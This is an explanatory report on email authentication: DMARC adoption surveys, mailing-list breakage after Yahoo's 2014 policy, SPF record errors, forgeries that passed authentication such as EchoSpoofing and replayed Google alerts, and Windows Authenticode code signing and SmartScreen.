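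Suppose Fern & Pine, the shop in the earlier example, changes its policy to p=none and sends 6,000 newsletters a day to Gmail users. If it signs them correctly, it meets Google's authentication rules. A fraudster then sends a few forged invoices under the shop's name to customers whose mail provider has no such rules. The invoices fail DMARC, but the shop has not asked the provider to act on failures. The provider's spam filter may still catch them. The shop can thus meet Google's rules for the mail it sends without using its DMARC policy to ask providers to quarantine or reject mail that other people send in its name.

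The number of domains that enforce DMARC has nonetheless grown a great deal. In January 2017, Hu and Wang found 7,258 domains in the top million with p=quarantine or p=reject, about 24% of those with a valid DMARC record. The 2026 total is about thirty times as high, and the share has roughly doubled. Berezin found that the share fell by 0.44 percentage points over thirty days in mid-2026, but that is a short period, and the share can fall while the number of enforcing domains rises if enough new adopters start with p=none.

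Other surveys give quite different adoption figures. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues) tracked the top 100,000 domains from April to December 2025, while EasyDMARC (2026) covered 1.8 million domains and DMARCguard about 5.5 million.

| Survey | Domains scanned | With DMARC | Enforcing, among those with DMARC | Enforcing, among all scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Länge and colleagues, April 2025 | 100,000 | 55.6% | 47.0% | 25.8% |
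| Berezin, July 2026 | 1 million | 45.8% | 46.9% | 21.5% |
| EasyDMARC, March 2026 | 1.8 million | 52.1% | 43.9% | 22.9% |
| DMARCguard, February 2026 | 5.5 million | 30.4% | 42.0% | 12.8% |

Longer lists include more obscure domains, whose owners are less likely to use DMARC. In DMARCguard's data, adoption was 62.5% among the 10,000 most popular domains, twice the overall rate. A larger scan by the security company Red Sift found DMARC on 14.9% of 73.3 million domains, according to Azad's (2026) article for DMARCguard. List length does not explain why EasyDMARC found higher adoption than Berezin, so differences in how the two lists rank domains probably also matter.

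The surveys also differ in what they count as enforcement. Berezin excludes policies that apply to only a percentage of failing mail, and Länge and colleagues also exclude domains that leave their subdomains unprotected. Still, all four put the enforcing share of domains with DMARC between 42% and 47%, so they differ mainly in how many domain owners they find publishing a record. The apparent gap between "12.8% enforce" and "46.9% enforce" arises largely because the first is a share of all domains and the second is a share of domains with DMARC.

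Large companies do much better than any of these averages. EasyDMARC found that 95% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had DMARC and more than 80% enforced it. Among the Inc. 5000, a list of fast-growing private companies, slightly more than half still had a monitoring policy. EasyDMARC attributes this to the number of outside services that send mail for these firms.

### Why owners stop at monitoring

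Many domain owners seem to have done only what the mailbox providers required. The most common DMARC record in Berezin's data, found on 58,064 domains, contains just the version number and p=none, with no address for reports. Another 32,682 domains have the same record without the final semicolon. Together these make up about a fifth of all the DMARC records in the count.

Domain owners who receive reports also move slowly. In April 2025, Länge and colleagues found 19,625 domains that collected reports but whose policies gave recipients no protection against forged mail. Eight months later, 2,225 of them (about 11%) had moved to consistent enforcement and still collected reports. Across the whole sample, 89% of domains stayed in the same category throughout the eight months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Azad, says most organizations report that they can move on from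 p=none after six to eight weeks.

Azad attributes the delay to the requirements, since the providers accept p=none, the standard advice is to start there, and no rule forces an owner to go further. Owners also still have to find every legitimate sender, as the administrators described in 2017. Microsoft recommends p=reject but does not require it, as Länge and colleagues note. If a provider did require p=reject, owners would be pushed to enforce before they had found all their legitimate senders, and they would lose some genuine mail.

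Stricter rules for bulk senders would not cover domains that send little or no mail, which fraudsters can also forge. When Hu and Wang ran their scans, office.com had no mail service, but it hosted the web page for Microsoft Office, so a forged message from that domain could easily have fooled the software's users.

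## Misconfigured records and legitimate mail lost to strict policies

In April 2014 Yahoo changed its DMARC policy to p=reject, and its users could no longer post reliably to mailing lists. AOL adopted the same policy later that month. Both companies wanted to stop forgeries, but their policies also applied to genuine messages that reached readers through another organization's server. Domain owners can also lose genuine mail through mistakes in their SPF records. Many SPF records approve so many servers that a forger may be able to use one of them.

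### Yahoo's change of policy

Yahoo had apparently seen many phishing messages with forged Yahoo addresses, according to Virus Bulletin's *Yahoo's DMARC policy wreaks havoc among mailing lists* (2014). Under its new policy, Yahoo asked every other provider to refuse mail from a yahoo.com address if the message failed DMARC.

John Levine, who later co-edited the 2026 DMARC specification, ran several small mailing lists, including one for a church. Levine's *Yahoo addresses a security problem by breaking every mailing list* (2014) reports that when a member of the church list posted from a Yahoo account, Gmail, Hotmail, Comcast and Yahoo itself all refused copies of the message. In *DMARC from the perspective of the listadmin* (2014), another list operator reports that about a third of the addresses on almost all of their community lists were bouncing mail from Yahoo users. That operator believed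 Gmail was not yet following Yahoo's policy, so the damage may have varied from list to list.

Simes (2014), in *Yahoo DMARC breakage*, a discussion among network operators, confirmed the problem on several mailing lists and held all posts from Yahoo addresses for review. In the same discussion, Levine (2014) complained that Yahoo had not warned list operators.

Levine thought Yahoo could have solved its problem by having its own servers refuse outside mail with a Yahoo sender address. That would have protected Yahoo's users, whom Levine understood to be the fraudsters' targets, but not people at other providers who received forged Yahoo mail.

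### A list message, step by step

Suppose Rosa has a Yahoo address and posts to a folk-dance list at folkdance.example. The list's server adds "[Dance]" to the subject line and a two-line footer to the body, then sends a copy to each subscriber. It puts its own address in MAIL FROM so that it receives any failure notices.

| | Sent directly by Yahoo | Sent through the list |
|---|---|---|
| From line | rosa@yahoo.com | rosa@yahoo.com |
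| MAIL FROM | rosa@yahoo.com | bounces@folkdance.example |
| SPF | passes and aligns | passes, but for folkdance.example |
| Yahoo's DKIM signature | valid and aligned | broken by the footer and subject tag |
| DMARC | passes | fails |

The list can add its own DKIM signature, but that signature is for folkdance.example, which does not align with yahoo.com. The message therefore fails DMARC under a p=reject policy. A subscriber's provider that follows the policy refuses the message and returns an error to the list's server.

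List software commonly treats repeated errors as a sign that a subscriber's address no longer works. Suppose the list has 200 subscribers, 120 of them at providers that follow Yahoo's policy, and the software removes an address after five errors. After five posts from Rosa, the software could remove those 120 people, many of whom have never had a Yahoo account.

Providers refused mail from Levine's lists even though the lists had no history of spam and had correct SPF and DKIM for their own domains. Some engineers had expected providers to recognize well-run lists and exempt them.

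Simple forwarding does less damage. In Herr and Levine's example, a bank writes to a customer's university alumni address, and the university forwards the mail to the customer's real mailbox. SPF usually fails because the university's server is not on the bank's list of authorized servers. But if the university leaves the message unchanged, the bank's DKIM signature remains valid and the message passes DMARC. If the bank relied on SPF alone, the message could be lost.

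### Rewriting the sender's address

List operators fixed the problem by changing the From line. The list might replace rosa@yahoo.com with its own address, or with a coded one, such as rosa=yahoo.com@user.folkdance.example, that its server can convert back to the original. The visible domain then belongs to the list, so the list's SPF result or DKIM signature aligns with that domain and the message passes.

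According to Herr and Levine, all mailing-list software now has some workaround of this kind, and operators have accepted these workarounds although they are far from ideal. If the list replaces Rosa's address with its own, a subscriber who wants to answer her privately may write to everyone by mistake, and a filter that looks for her address will miss her posts. The pass also no longer confirms that Yahoo sent the message, so readers must trust the list to name the author correctly. They get used to seeing a familiar name beside an unfamiliar address, which is also how a display-name forgery looks.

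### ARC and the problem of trusting forwarders

Engineers also looked for a way to avoid changing the From line. Their main attempt was the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), which DMARC's developers announced in October 2015. The IETF published it as an experimental protocol in July 2019 (*RFC 8617 “The Authenticated Received Chain” Published*, 2019).

Under ARC, the folk-dance list would check Rosa's message on arrival, record in a header that the message had passed DMARC for yahoo.com, and sign that statement and the altered message. Any later server that forwarded the message could add its own statement and signature. The final receiver could then verify who had made each statement and that nobody had changed it.

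But a fraudster can sign a false statement just as easily. If freshpost.example states that a forged message passed Yahoo's checks when it arrived, the signature proves only that freshpost.example made the statement. The receiver still has to decide whether to believe it, which requires a record of each forwarder's past conduct. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) reports that nobody managed to build such a reputation system for the whole internet in ten years. Receivers instead kept lists of forwarders they trusted, which worked between known partners but left out the many small forwarders. ARC also did not show what a forwarder had changed, so a receiver could not tell an added footer from a replaced bank account number.

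Adams and Levine recommend that operators stop deploying ARC across the internet. Their proposal was still a draft in October 2026, and not everyone in the IETF's DMARC group agreed with its timing. Seth (2026) argued on the group's mailing list that the IETF should retire ARC only when a replacement was available, and said there was evidence that ARC was strongly adopted. Herr and Levine say no method of this kind has become widely used. They may disagree partly because they measure adoption differently, since a server can add ARC headers without any receiver relying on them to accept mail.

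### DKIM2

The intended replacement is a redesign of DKIM. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) requires a forwarder that changes a message to include a "recipe" for undoing the change. If Rosa's message had ten lines and the list added two, the recipe would be to keep the first ten and restore the old subject line. The receiver would rebuild the original, compare its hashes with those Yahoo signed, and check Yahoo's signature. It could also see exactly what the list had added.

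Each server that passes the message on adds a signature covering the MAIL FROM address and the recipient's address it used. If a spammer resends a signed message to a million other people, their addresses will not match the signed recipient address, so receivers can detect the replay.

With DKIM2, a receiver must still decide whether a change is harmless. Some forwarders may be unable or unwilling to provide a full recipe. A company's security gateway, for example, might alter the body and supply an empty recipe. Clayton and colleagues expect this only where the gateway's operator has a contract with the next recipient, and warn that attempts to forward such a message further may fail.

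The version of November 1, 2026 is still a working-group draft. Employees of Yahoo, Google and the email company Fastmail wrote it, so two of the largest mailbox providers are at least involved in the design. Mailing list operators would also have to install new software before they could safely stop rewriting addresses.

### Errors in SPF records

Forwarding breaks mail even when the sender has set everything up correctly, and many senders have not. In the largest part of their SPF study, Czybik and colleagues scanned 12.8 million domains taken from five monthly rankings of popular websites, from January to May 2023. They fetched each domain's SPF record and followed every include entry to find all the IPv4 addresses the record approved.

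About 7.2 million of the domains (56.5%) had SPF records. Of these, 211,018 (2.9%) had an error that could stop the record from working.

| Error | Domains | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| The record refers to another record that is missing or unusable | 90,697 | 43.0% |
| More than ten DNS lookups | 49,421 | 23.4% |
| Faulty syntax | 38,296 | 18.1% |
| The record includes itself, directly or through other records | 19,356 | 9.2% |
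| Invalid IP address | 7,882 | 3.7% |
| Too many lookups that return nothing | 5,308 | 2.5% |
| The record redirects to itself | 58 | under 0.1% |

Many of the syntax errors were trivial. Administrators had put a space after a colon in 6,344 records and written "ipv4" instead of "ip4" in 4,216. Another 5,847 contained the opening "v=spf1" more than once, probably because someone had pasted together the instructions of several services. In 36,743 cases, a record referred to a domain that did not exist, which can be more dangerous. If the domain is available, an attacker can register it and publish an SPF record there that approves the attacker's own servers.

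The researchers sent 111,951 emails to the owners of faulty domains, and two weeks later the number of errors had fallen by 3.3%. The emails may have made little difference, because the number of missing records, which the researchers did not report to owners, fell by 2.9%, compared with 3.6% for the types of error they did report.

### How one faulty record affects thousands of domains

An include entry makes each customer's SPF result depend on a record the customer does not control. Czybik and colleagues found that the web host Bluehost told its customers to include a record that needed 14 DNS lookups, when the limit is 10. They counted 68,347 domains that included it, but their table lists only 49,421 domains with too many lookups, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

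Suppose a bakery follows Bluehost's instructions and later adds a newsletter service to the end of its SPF record. When a newsletter arrives, the receiver starts with Bluehost's entry and reaches the lookup limit before reaching the newsletter service's. SPF then returns a permanent error, even though the bakery followed both sets of instructions correctly. The newsletters can still pass DMARC if the service signs them with DKIM under the bakery's domain. Mail from a server that matches early in the record will pass SPF, so the bakery may not discover the error by sending its own test messages.

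Bluehost could repair all of its customers' records by shortening its own, while each customer could only remove or replace the entry. This may be why errors involving too many lookups fell by 1.6% after the researchers' emails, while syntax errors fell by 5.7%. Shared dependencies carry the same risk in software distribution, where one expired certificate can disable programs on many computers at once.

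### Records that approve too many servers

A valid SPF record can also authorize too many addresses. Czybik and colleagues found that 34.7% of domains with SPF authorized more than 100,000 IPv4 addresses, while about a third authorized fewer than 20. Almost all the very large totals came from include entries. Microsoft's record covered 491,520 addresses and Google's 328,960, while the record of the French host OVH covered only two.

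To test whether forgers could exploit such records, the researchers rented web space from five hosting companies for about €30 in total. They sent themselves messages under the names of other domains that had approved the same companies' servers. Four hosts let them do this, and the messages passed SPF. The researchers could have impersonated 26,095 domains, including those of banks, political parties and health insurers. Because a forger can put the same domain in MAIL FROM and the From line, such messages would also pass DMARC, even under p=reject.

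The number of approved addresses is only a rough guide to this risk. One vulnerable host's record covered just 514 addresses, while the host that blocked the forgeries had 672. The risk depends more on whether a host stops its customers from sending mail under one another's domains. Even a huge range of addresses may be fairly safe if every server in it does this, but a single shared server that doesn't is unsafe.

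Domain owners publish broad SPF records partly to avoid leaving out a genuine sender. Herr and Levine add that receivers' past leniency toward SPF failures encouraged owners to list very large networks.

### The burden on small senders

Google's 2024 rules and Microsoft's 2025 rules are strictest for bulk senders, but even the smallest sender to Gmail needs SPF or DKIM. The cost of setting up the records depends little on how much mail they cover. If a consultant charges $500, a club that sends 2,000 messages a year pays 25 cents per message in the first year, while a retailer that sends a million pays a twentieth of a cent. Many small organizations avoid this expense by using a host that sets up authentication for them or by copying the host's instructions, so they are exposed to mistakes like Bluehost's.

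A community group whose mailing list has 1,000 Gmail subscribers and five posts in one day sends 5,000 messages, enough for Google to classify it as a bulk sender. Its volunteers then have to meet the same authentication requirements as a large retailer. Google's published results do not show how often such groups failed to comply and lost genuine mail.

### Why lost mail is hard to count

There is also little evidence of how much genuine mail is lost overall. Herr and Levine write that receivers frequently reject list mail with an unchanged From line, but give no figure. The list operators of 2014 described their own lists, and those with the worst problems had the most reason to write. Czybik and colleagues counted faulty records rather than refused messages, and gave an unused domain the same weight as a busy one.

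When a message fails authentication, the receiver can refuse it with an error that mentions DMARC, which helps an honest sender find the fault but may also help an attacker. Or the receiver can report successful delivery and silently discard the message. The sender then has no sign that anything went wrong, and the intended reader may not know the message existed.

### Finding forgotten senders before enforcement

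DMARC's reports let a domain owner find many of these problems before asking receivers to act on failures. If Fern & Pine, the shop in the earlier examples, had started with p=none, one day's reports might have contained the first three columns below. The shop would have had to work out the fourth itself.

| Sending server | Messages | DMARC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198.51.100.17 | 1,150 | pass | Sendwell's invoices |
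| 192.0.2.88 | 35 | fail | a forgotten booking system |
| 192.0.2.140 | 12 | fail | a mailing list an employee posts to |
| 203.0.113.66 | 400 | fail | a fraudster |

A shop's booking system and a fraudster can both appear in the shop's DMARC reports as unfamiliar addresses whose mail fails authentication. If the shop mistakes its booking system for a fraudster and moves its DMARC policy to p=reject, it may lose its booking confirmations.

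For domains whose users might post to mailing lists, Herr and Levine recommend at least a month of p=none, then an equally long period of p=quarantine, before any move to p=reject. Under p=quarantine, recipients can usually still find failing mail in their spam folders. List servers also receive no errors for mail that providers have accepted, so they don't unsubscribe anyone over it. But a month may be too short to find every sender, since a charity that mails tax receipts each January will not see them in reports from June.

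Some losses never appear in the reports. If an SPF record ends in -all, a receiver may refuse a message from an unlisted server before seeing the From line or the DKIM signature. A message whose signature would have let it pass DMARC can be lost this way, and the receiver has no From domain to report it under.

Monitoring also works best for mail the owner can fix. Fern & Pine can set up DKIM on its booking system, but it cannot make the folk-dance list change its software. Yahoo was in the same position in 2014 with thousands of lists. It could have learned from reports that list mail would fail, but the lists' operators had to make the repairs.

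## Forged and fraudulent mail that survived authentication

Strict DMARC policies block some genuine mail, yet fraudulent mail still reaches inboxes. Receivers deliver some of it even though it fails DMARC, often because the impersonated domain's owner has asked them to take no action on failures. Other forgeries pass because two pieces of software identify different senders for the same message, or because a service authorized to send for the domain relays them. Fraudsters can also pass the checks without forging the sender's address, by sending from a domain or account they control.

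| How the mail gets through | DMARC result | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver delivers mail that fails | fail | the receiver |
| The impersonated domain has a monitoring policy or no record | fail or none | the domain's owner |
| Software components read the sender differently | false pass | makers of mail software |
| An authorized service relays a forgery | pass | the service and its customer |
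| Someone resends a genuine signed message | pass | the signer, in part |
| The fraudster owns a similar domain or has taken over an account | pass | spam filters and account security |

### Receivers that delivered forgeries

*End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks* (Hu and Wang, 2018) tested how 35 email providers handled forged mail. Hu and Wang opened an account with each provider and sent each account 1,500 forged messages in December 2017 and January 2018. They used sender addresses from 30 popular domains, five kinds of content and two kinds of IP address, and sent every combination five times. Thirty-four of the providers put at least one forgery in the inbox. The exception, Hotmail, kept all of them out of the inbox, but it delivered a forgery, with a warning, when the researchers used the address of someone in the recipient's contacts.

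Ten of the 30 domains had no authentication records, ten had a policy of none and ten had a policy of reject. Averaging the providers' results gives these shares of forgeries that reached the inbox:

| Checks the provider made | No records | Policy of none | Policy of reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF, DKIM and DMARC (16 providers) | 60% | 45% | 13% |
| SPF or DKIM, but not DMARC (15) | about 50% | 37% | 28% |
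| No checks (4) | 94% | 95% | 94% |

Across all the domains, providers that checked DMARC delivered 39.0% of the forgeries, and those that checked only SPF or DKIM delivered 39.3%. Hu and Wang concluded that the DMARC check had a relatively minor effect. But DMARC could make little difference to two-thirds of the forgeries, because they used domains whose owners had not asked receivers to act. For domains with a policy of reject, providers that checked DMARC delivered less than half the share delivered by those that checked only SPF or DKIM.

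In *Re-examining Email Spoofing in the Context of Spear Phishing*, Wang reports that providers delivered an average of 13% of forged messages when both sides had strict settings. Ten of the 16 providers, including Gmail and Yahoo, delivered none, while Fastmail delivered 64%. But Gmail delivered 93% of forgeries from domains with no authentication records.

The researchers gave spam filters little to react to, since most of their messages had harmless content and each provider received only one every ten minutes. A mass campaign would probably have had a smaller share of its messages delivered, but a fraudster who writes to one accountant sends mail much like the researchers' own. The results are also from before Google began requiring authentication in 2022.

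Only nine providers displayed a warning on at least some forged mail, and only four of the 28 with mobile apps did so in the app. At 25 providers, forging the address of an existing contact could make the message look more convincing, because the mail program added the contact's real photo, details or past correspondence. In a separate experiment with 488 people, 48.9% of those who opened a forged message without a warning clicked its link, compared with 37.2% of those who saw a warning.

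Some receivers still fail to act on the results of their checks. Since May 2025, Microsoft has seen more phishing that appears to come from inside the recipient's organization. The affected organizations route incoming mail through another service before it reaches Microsoft 365, and have either weak policies or a misconfigured connection between the two services. One forged password notice failed SPF and DMARC and had no DKIM signature, but Microsoft's system took no action because of the routing. Another message included a fake conversation with the company's chief executive and an invoice for $9,860. Microsoft catches most of these attempts, and organizations whose mail goes straight to Microsoft 365 are not exposed to them.

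### Domains whose owners ask for no action

*North Korean Actors Exploit Weak DMARC Security Policies to Mask Spearphishing Efforts* (2024), an advisory from the FBI, the US State Department and the National Security Agency, describes how Kimsuky, a North Korean intelligence group, exploited monitoring-only DMARC policies. The group poses as journalists, academics and think-tank staff to get information from experts on East Asia.

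On January 1, 2024, the group sent an expert an invitation to speak at a conference for a $500 fee. The From line contained a real think tank's address, but the message came from a university's mail system, to which the group had apparently gained access. SPF and DKIM both passed for the university, but neither aligned with the think tank's domain, so the message failed DMARC. The think tank's DMARC policy was p=none, and the message reached the expert's inbox. Any reply would go to a separate account that the group controlled.

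Google introduced its bulk-sender rules a month later, but they might not have stopped this invitation, because smaller senders need only SPF or DKIM and it passed both.

The group also impersonated a journalist whose news outlet had no DMARC policy. The message asked the recipient to reply to a "personal account," claiming that the journalist's work account would soon be blocked, which would explain the unfamiliar address to a cautious reader.

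The three agencies recommended p=quarantine or p=reject, with reports turned on. Länge and colleagues point out that even a domain with p=reject may be open to forgery if its owner has set a weaker policy for subdomains. A fraudster can then invent an address at support.fernandpine.example, a subdomain the shop has never used. Fraudsters also have many unprotected domains to choose from, since most popular domains still do not enforce DMARC.

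### Software that disagrees about the sender

The checks can also go wrong when the domain owner and the receiver have both chosen strict settings. One program on the receiving server may authenticate an address while another program displays a different one. Let A(m) be the sender address that the server authenticates in a message m, and D(m) the address that the reader sees. The reader can rely on the check only if

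```
A(m) = D(m)   for every message m that an attacker could write
```

Chen, Paxson and Jiang (2020) tested ten email providers and 19 mail programs in *Composition Kills*, and found 18 types of attack that could get forged mail past authentication. In one test, Gmail showed a forged message as signed by facebook.com.

At six of the providers, components of the same server handled messages inconsistently. For example, the SPF component could approve one domain while the DMARC component compared a different domain with the From line. All ten providers were vulnerable to inconsistencies between the server and the mail program. All ten also accepted genuine signed messages after an attacker had added deceptive content in places the DKIM signature did not cover.

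Chen and colleagues blame several features of email's design. The standards are ambiguous in places, and programs tend to accept badly formed messages so that users don't lose mail. Two programs may then repair the same faulty address in reasonable but different ways. A server with separate components for SPF, DKIM, DMARC, DNS and the mail program itself has ten pairs of components that could interpret the same data differently.

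*Forward Pass* (2023) traces the difficulty to engineers adding the protocols one at a time to a system already in use, each to address a slightly different threat. Jiang and Paxson report in *You have No Idea Who Sent that Email* that the affected companies were fixing the flaws. But fixing one disagreement does not rule out others. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness in *FakeBehalf*, in the feature that lets one person send mail on behalf of another. That feature relies on an extra sender field that the checks do not authenticate.

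Both teams showed what an attacker could do. They did not measure how often criminals did it, and criminals had easier methods.

### EchoSpoofing: forgeries signed with the real key

In the first half of 2024, fraudsters sent millions of messages a day under the names of Disney, IBM, Nike, Best Buy and other companies. The messages passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, though no one had stolen a key. Guardio Labs' *EchoSpoofing* traces them to servers run by Proofpoint, an email security company that protects 87 of the 100 largest US companies.

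Many of Proofpoint's customers write their mail in Microsoft 365, which hands it to Proofpoint. Proofpoint then signs the mail with the customer's DKIM key and sends it from a server on the customer's SPF list, much as Sendwell does for Fern & Pine in the earlier example. Proofpoint therefore has to make sure that mail arriving from Microsoft really comes from the customer.

ITPro's *A flaw in Proofpoint’s anti-phishing platform allowed a hacker to send millions* quotes Proofpoint's researchers, who explained that the usual setting let customers accept mail for relay from Microsoft 365 accounts without specifying which accounts. Proofpoint's server recognized Microsoft by its IP addresses, which all Microsoft 365 customers share. So the fraudsters sent forged messages through their own Microsoft accounts, and Proofpoint signed them as Disney's.

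Guardio Labs estimates that attackers sent an average of 3 million forged messages a day from about January 2024, with peaks of 14 million. If that average held for five months, the total was around 450 million. Disney's DMARC policy at the time was p=none, but p=reject would not have blocked the messages, because they passed DMARC. Revoking the DKIM key Disney had given Proofpoint would not have stopped them either, because they also passed SPF, and DMARC needs only one aligned pass.

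Proofpoint noticed the activity in late March and began warning customers. Jaren (2024), a Proofpoint employee, wrote on a mailing list for mail operators that correct configuration was ultimately up to the customers. Guardio Labs replied that most customers did not know about the risk and that the default setting was insecure. Proofpoint was better placed to fix the problem, because one change to its setup screen could help every customer, while each customer could repair only its own account. Proofpoint did change the screen, and administrators now approve particular Microsoft accounts. The new check uses a label that Microsoft adds to outgoing mail but has not officially documented and could change.

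Some hosting companies have the same weakness. They let customers forge mail from one another's domains, and the forged mail passes SPF checks because those domains have broad SPF records. In both cases the domain owner has authorized a shared service that does not properly separate its customers.

### A genuine Google message, sent again

In April 2025, a fraudster replayed a message that Google had signed. The British consumer organization Which? reports that the developer Nick Johnson received a "Security alert" from a Google address, saying he had been served with a subpoena. The message got past Google's filters.

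According to the email security company Abnormal AI, the fraudster had written the false legal notice into the name of an app registered with Google. When the fraudster gave the app access to their own account, Google automatically sent that account an alert that included the app's name. Google signed the alert, and the fraudster forwarded it to other people unchanged.

The fraudster had changed nothing in the message, so Google's signature remained valid and the message passed DMARC, even though it arrived from a server unrelated to Google. The signature proved that Google's system had produced the text, but a reader could easily conclude that Google had written it.

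Signers can reduce the risk by not letting strangers put free text into automated messages, and DKIM2 would help receivers detect replay. Designers of agent signatures face a similar problem.

### Similar-looking domains and hijacked accounts

Because DMARC protects only the exact domain, a customer who receives an invoice from fern-and-pine.example has to notice that this is not the shop's domain. The three US agencies list slightly misspelled domains among the signs of a Kimsuky message, so a think tank that adopts p=reject may only push the group to use them.

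Taking over a real account is harder, but it gives the fraudster the correct domain, an established good reputation and often past conversations to imitate. Microsoft's *Malicious OAuth applications abuse cloud email services to spread spam* (2022) describes attackers who took over organizations' cloud accounts, installed malicious applications and used the organizations' own email services to send spam.

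Many of the costliest email frauds are business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive, colleague or supplier to obtain a payment, often using a hijacked account or a domain that resembles the real one. IC3, the FBI's center for internet crime complaints, recorded $3 billion in losses from it in 2025. Only investment fraud cost more, at $8.6 billion. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* puts the total for all cyber fraud at more than $17 billion, so business email compromise accounted for roughly a sixth. The FBI's totals depend on victims reporting their losses, and they do not separate forged domains from lookalike domains or hijacked accounts. They show that business email compromise remains very profitable, but not how much of it authentication could have stopped.

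### How much phishing passes DMARC

The security company Darktrace analyzed 17.8 million phishing emails and found that 62% passed DMARC, according to Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024). DMARC may stop more than the remaining 38%, because the sample probably excludes forgeries that receivers refused before Darktrace's software saw them, as well as any that fraudsters never sent because they expected them to fail.

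Genuine mail also fails authentication. DMARCPulse's *Why 46% of All Emails Fail DMARC* reports Cloudflare's finding, published in March 2026, that nearly 46% of 450 million emails failed DMARC. DMARCPulse attributes much of this to legitimate senders with faulty settings. It may have an interest in that explanation because it writes for companies that might need help with DMARC, but researchers have also found faulty records, which makes the explanation plausible.

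These failures make DMARC less useful for recognizing fraud. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are phishing, and 62% of the phishing passes. The value of the result then depends on how much genuine mail passes:

| Genuine mail that passes | Phishing among mail that passes | Phishing among mail that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 620 of 94,670 (0.7%) | 380 of 5,330 (7.1%) |
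| 60% | 620 of 60,020 (1.0%) | 380 of 39,980 (1.0%) |

If 95% of genuine mail passes authentication, a message that fails is about eleven times as likely to be phishing as one that passes, although 93% of failing messages are still genuine. If only 60% of genuine mail passes, the result barely helps the provider identify phishing. Rules that push honest senders to authenticate their mail make a failure better evidence of phishing, even if fraudsters change nothing.

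### Domain reputation and the cost of impersonation

In *Email authentication*, an article for the email provider Fastmail, Archebelle-Smith accepts that a scammer with a similar domain will pass the checks, but argues that authentication still makes impersonation significantly more costly and complex. Hu and Wang's experiments support this. Providers that checked DMARC delivered far fewer forgeries of domains with a reject policy than of domains with no records.

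National figures are harder to interpret. BetaNews' *Less than eight percent of top domains implement the toughest DMARC protection* reports that the share of phishing emails accepted in the United States fell from 68.8% in 2023 to 14.2%, and that countries with strict DMARC mandates saw the largest reductions. The US mandate is a 2017 directive that binds only federal agencies, so it is unlikely to explain a sudden fall after 2023. Google and Yahoo's 2024 bulk-sender rules fit the timing better, but they also apply in countries without mandates.

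Authentication also lets a receiver attach a reputation to a domain. If a fraudster sends 2,000 messages from freshpost.example and recipients report 60 of them as spam, the complaint rate is 3%, ten times the limit Google sets for bulk senders, and the receiver can start blocking the domain. If the fraudster could use Fern & Pine's address instead, the receiver could not tell whether the shop deserved the complaints, and would have to either block a genuine business or let the fraud continue.

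The EchoSpoofing fraudsters relayed their mail through Microsoft and Proofpoint to avoid this kind of filtering. Guardio Labs note that mail sent directly from the fraudsters' temporary servers, which had no good reputation, would have gone to spam folders. Mail relayed through the two companies benefited from their reputations, and receivers could not block those companies' servers because they also carry a huge amount of genuine mail. Malware authors have a similar reason to want a trusted software publisher's signature.

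A fraudster can also abandon a blocked domain and register another. If a domain costs $10 and lasts for 2,000 messages, it adds half a cent to the cost of each one. That could ruin a spammer who earns a tenth of a cent per message, but even the full $10 would hardly matter to someone sending a single fake invoice for $9,860, who may be paid before the receiver gets any complaints.

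## Windows code signing and signed malware

Authenticode, Microsoft's standard for signing programs, relies on an identity check that registering an internet domain does not require. A software publisher must prove who it is to a certificate authority before Windows will display its verified name. Malware authors have got around this check by stealing honest publishers' keys and by obtaining certificates under false names. Once they have signed a malicious program, it is hard to withdraw trust from it without also harming honest publishers' programs.

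### How a publisher signs a program

Kim, Kwon and Dumitras (2017), in *Certified Malware*, describe the procedure:

1. The publisher generates a key pair and applies to a certificate authority.
2. The authority checks the publisher's identity and issues a certificate, which contains the publisher's name, its public key and the dates between which the certificate is valid. The authority signs the certificate with its own key.
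3. The publisher computes a hash of the program and signs it with the private key.
4. The publisher sends the hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the result.
5. The publisher distributes the program with the signature, certificate and timestamp attached.

The authority's own certificate may come from another authority. Windows follows this chain until it reaches a "root" certificate it already trusts. Any trusted authority can certify any publisher, so a careless one can issue an impostor a certificate in the name of a company it has never dealt with. A DKIM key, by contrast, works only for the domain whose owner published it.

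The optional timestamp proves that the publisher signed the program while the certificate was valid, so Windows continues to accept the signature after the certificate expires. This matters because people keep programs for years after that. Malware authors can get timestamps too, so a valid, timestamped signature on a malicious program remains valid indefinitely unless the authority revokes the certificate.

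### What Windows checks at launch

Windows first checks that the signature matches the program and follows the chain of certificates to a trusted root. It also compares the timestamp with the certificate's dates and checks whether the authority has revoked the certificate.

A failed check often leads only to a warning. When a program asks for administrator rights, Windows shows the publisher's name if the signature is valid and "unknown" if it is not, but the user can approve the request either way. Kim and colleagues found that Windows 7, 8.1 and 10 gave no warning about a program with an invalid signature copied from a USB drive, unless it asked for administrator rights. Windows has been stricter about drivers, and some other platforms have made signing compulsory for ordinary programs too.

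For downloaded programs, Windows also consults SmartScreen, Microsoft's reputation service. Browsers mark files that come from the internet, and when a user opens a marked program, Windows sends SmartScreen the file's hash and details of the signing certificate. The possible results appear in text/plain's *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (2024), a guide by Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's security software:

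| SmartScreen's result | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Known good | The program runs without a prompt |
| Known bad | A red dialog blocks the program |
| Unknown | A warning interrupts the launch, and the user must confirm |
| Service unreachable | A notice that SmartScreen cannot help, and the user must confirm |

Windows usually treats a correctly signed program from a new publisher as unknown. Microsoft tells developers that building a good reputation can take several weeks and hundreds of clean installations, though it gives no exact threshold. Signing still helps, because reputation attaches to the certificate as well as to the file. Each update has a new hash, so an unsigned program updated twelve times a year starts with no reputation twelve times, while signed updates can benefit from the certificate's existing reputation.

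Publishers could once skip the wait by buying an Extended Validation (EV) certificate, which authorities sell after a stricter identity check. From about 2013 to 2019, SmartScreen gave every file with an EV signature a good reputation by default. Microsoft has since ended this, and EV certificates now have to build a reputation like any others.

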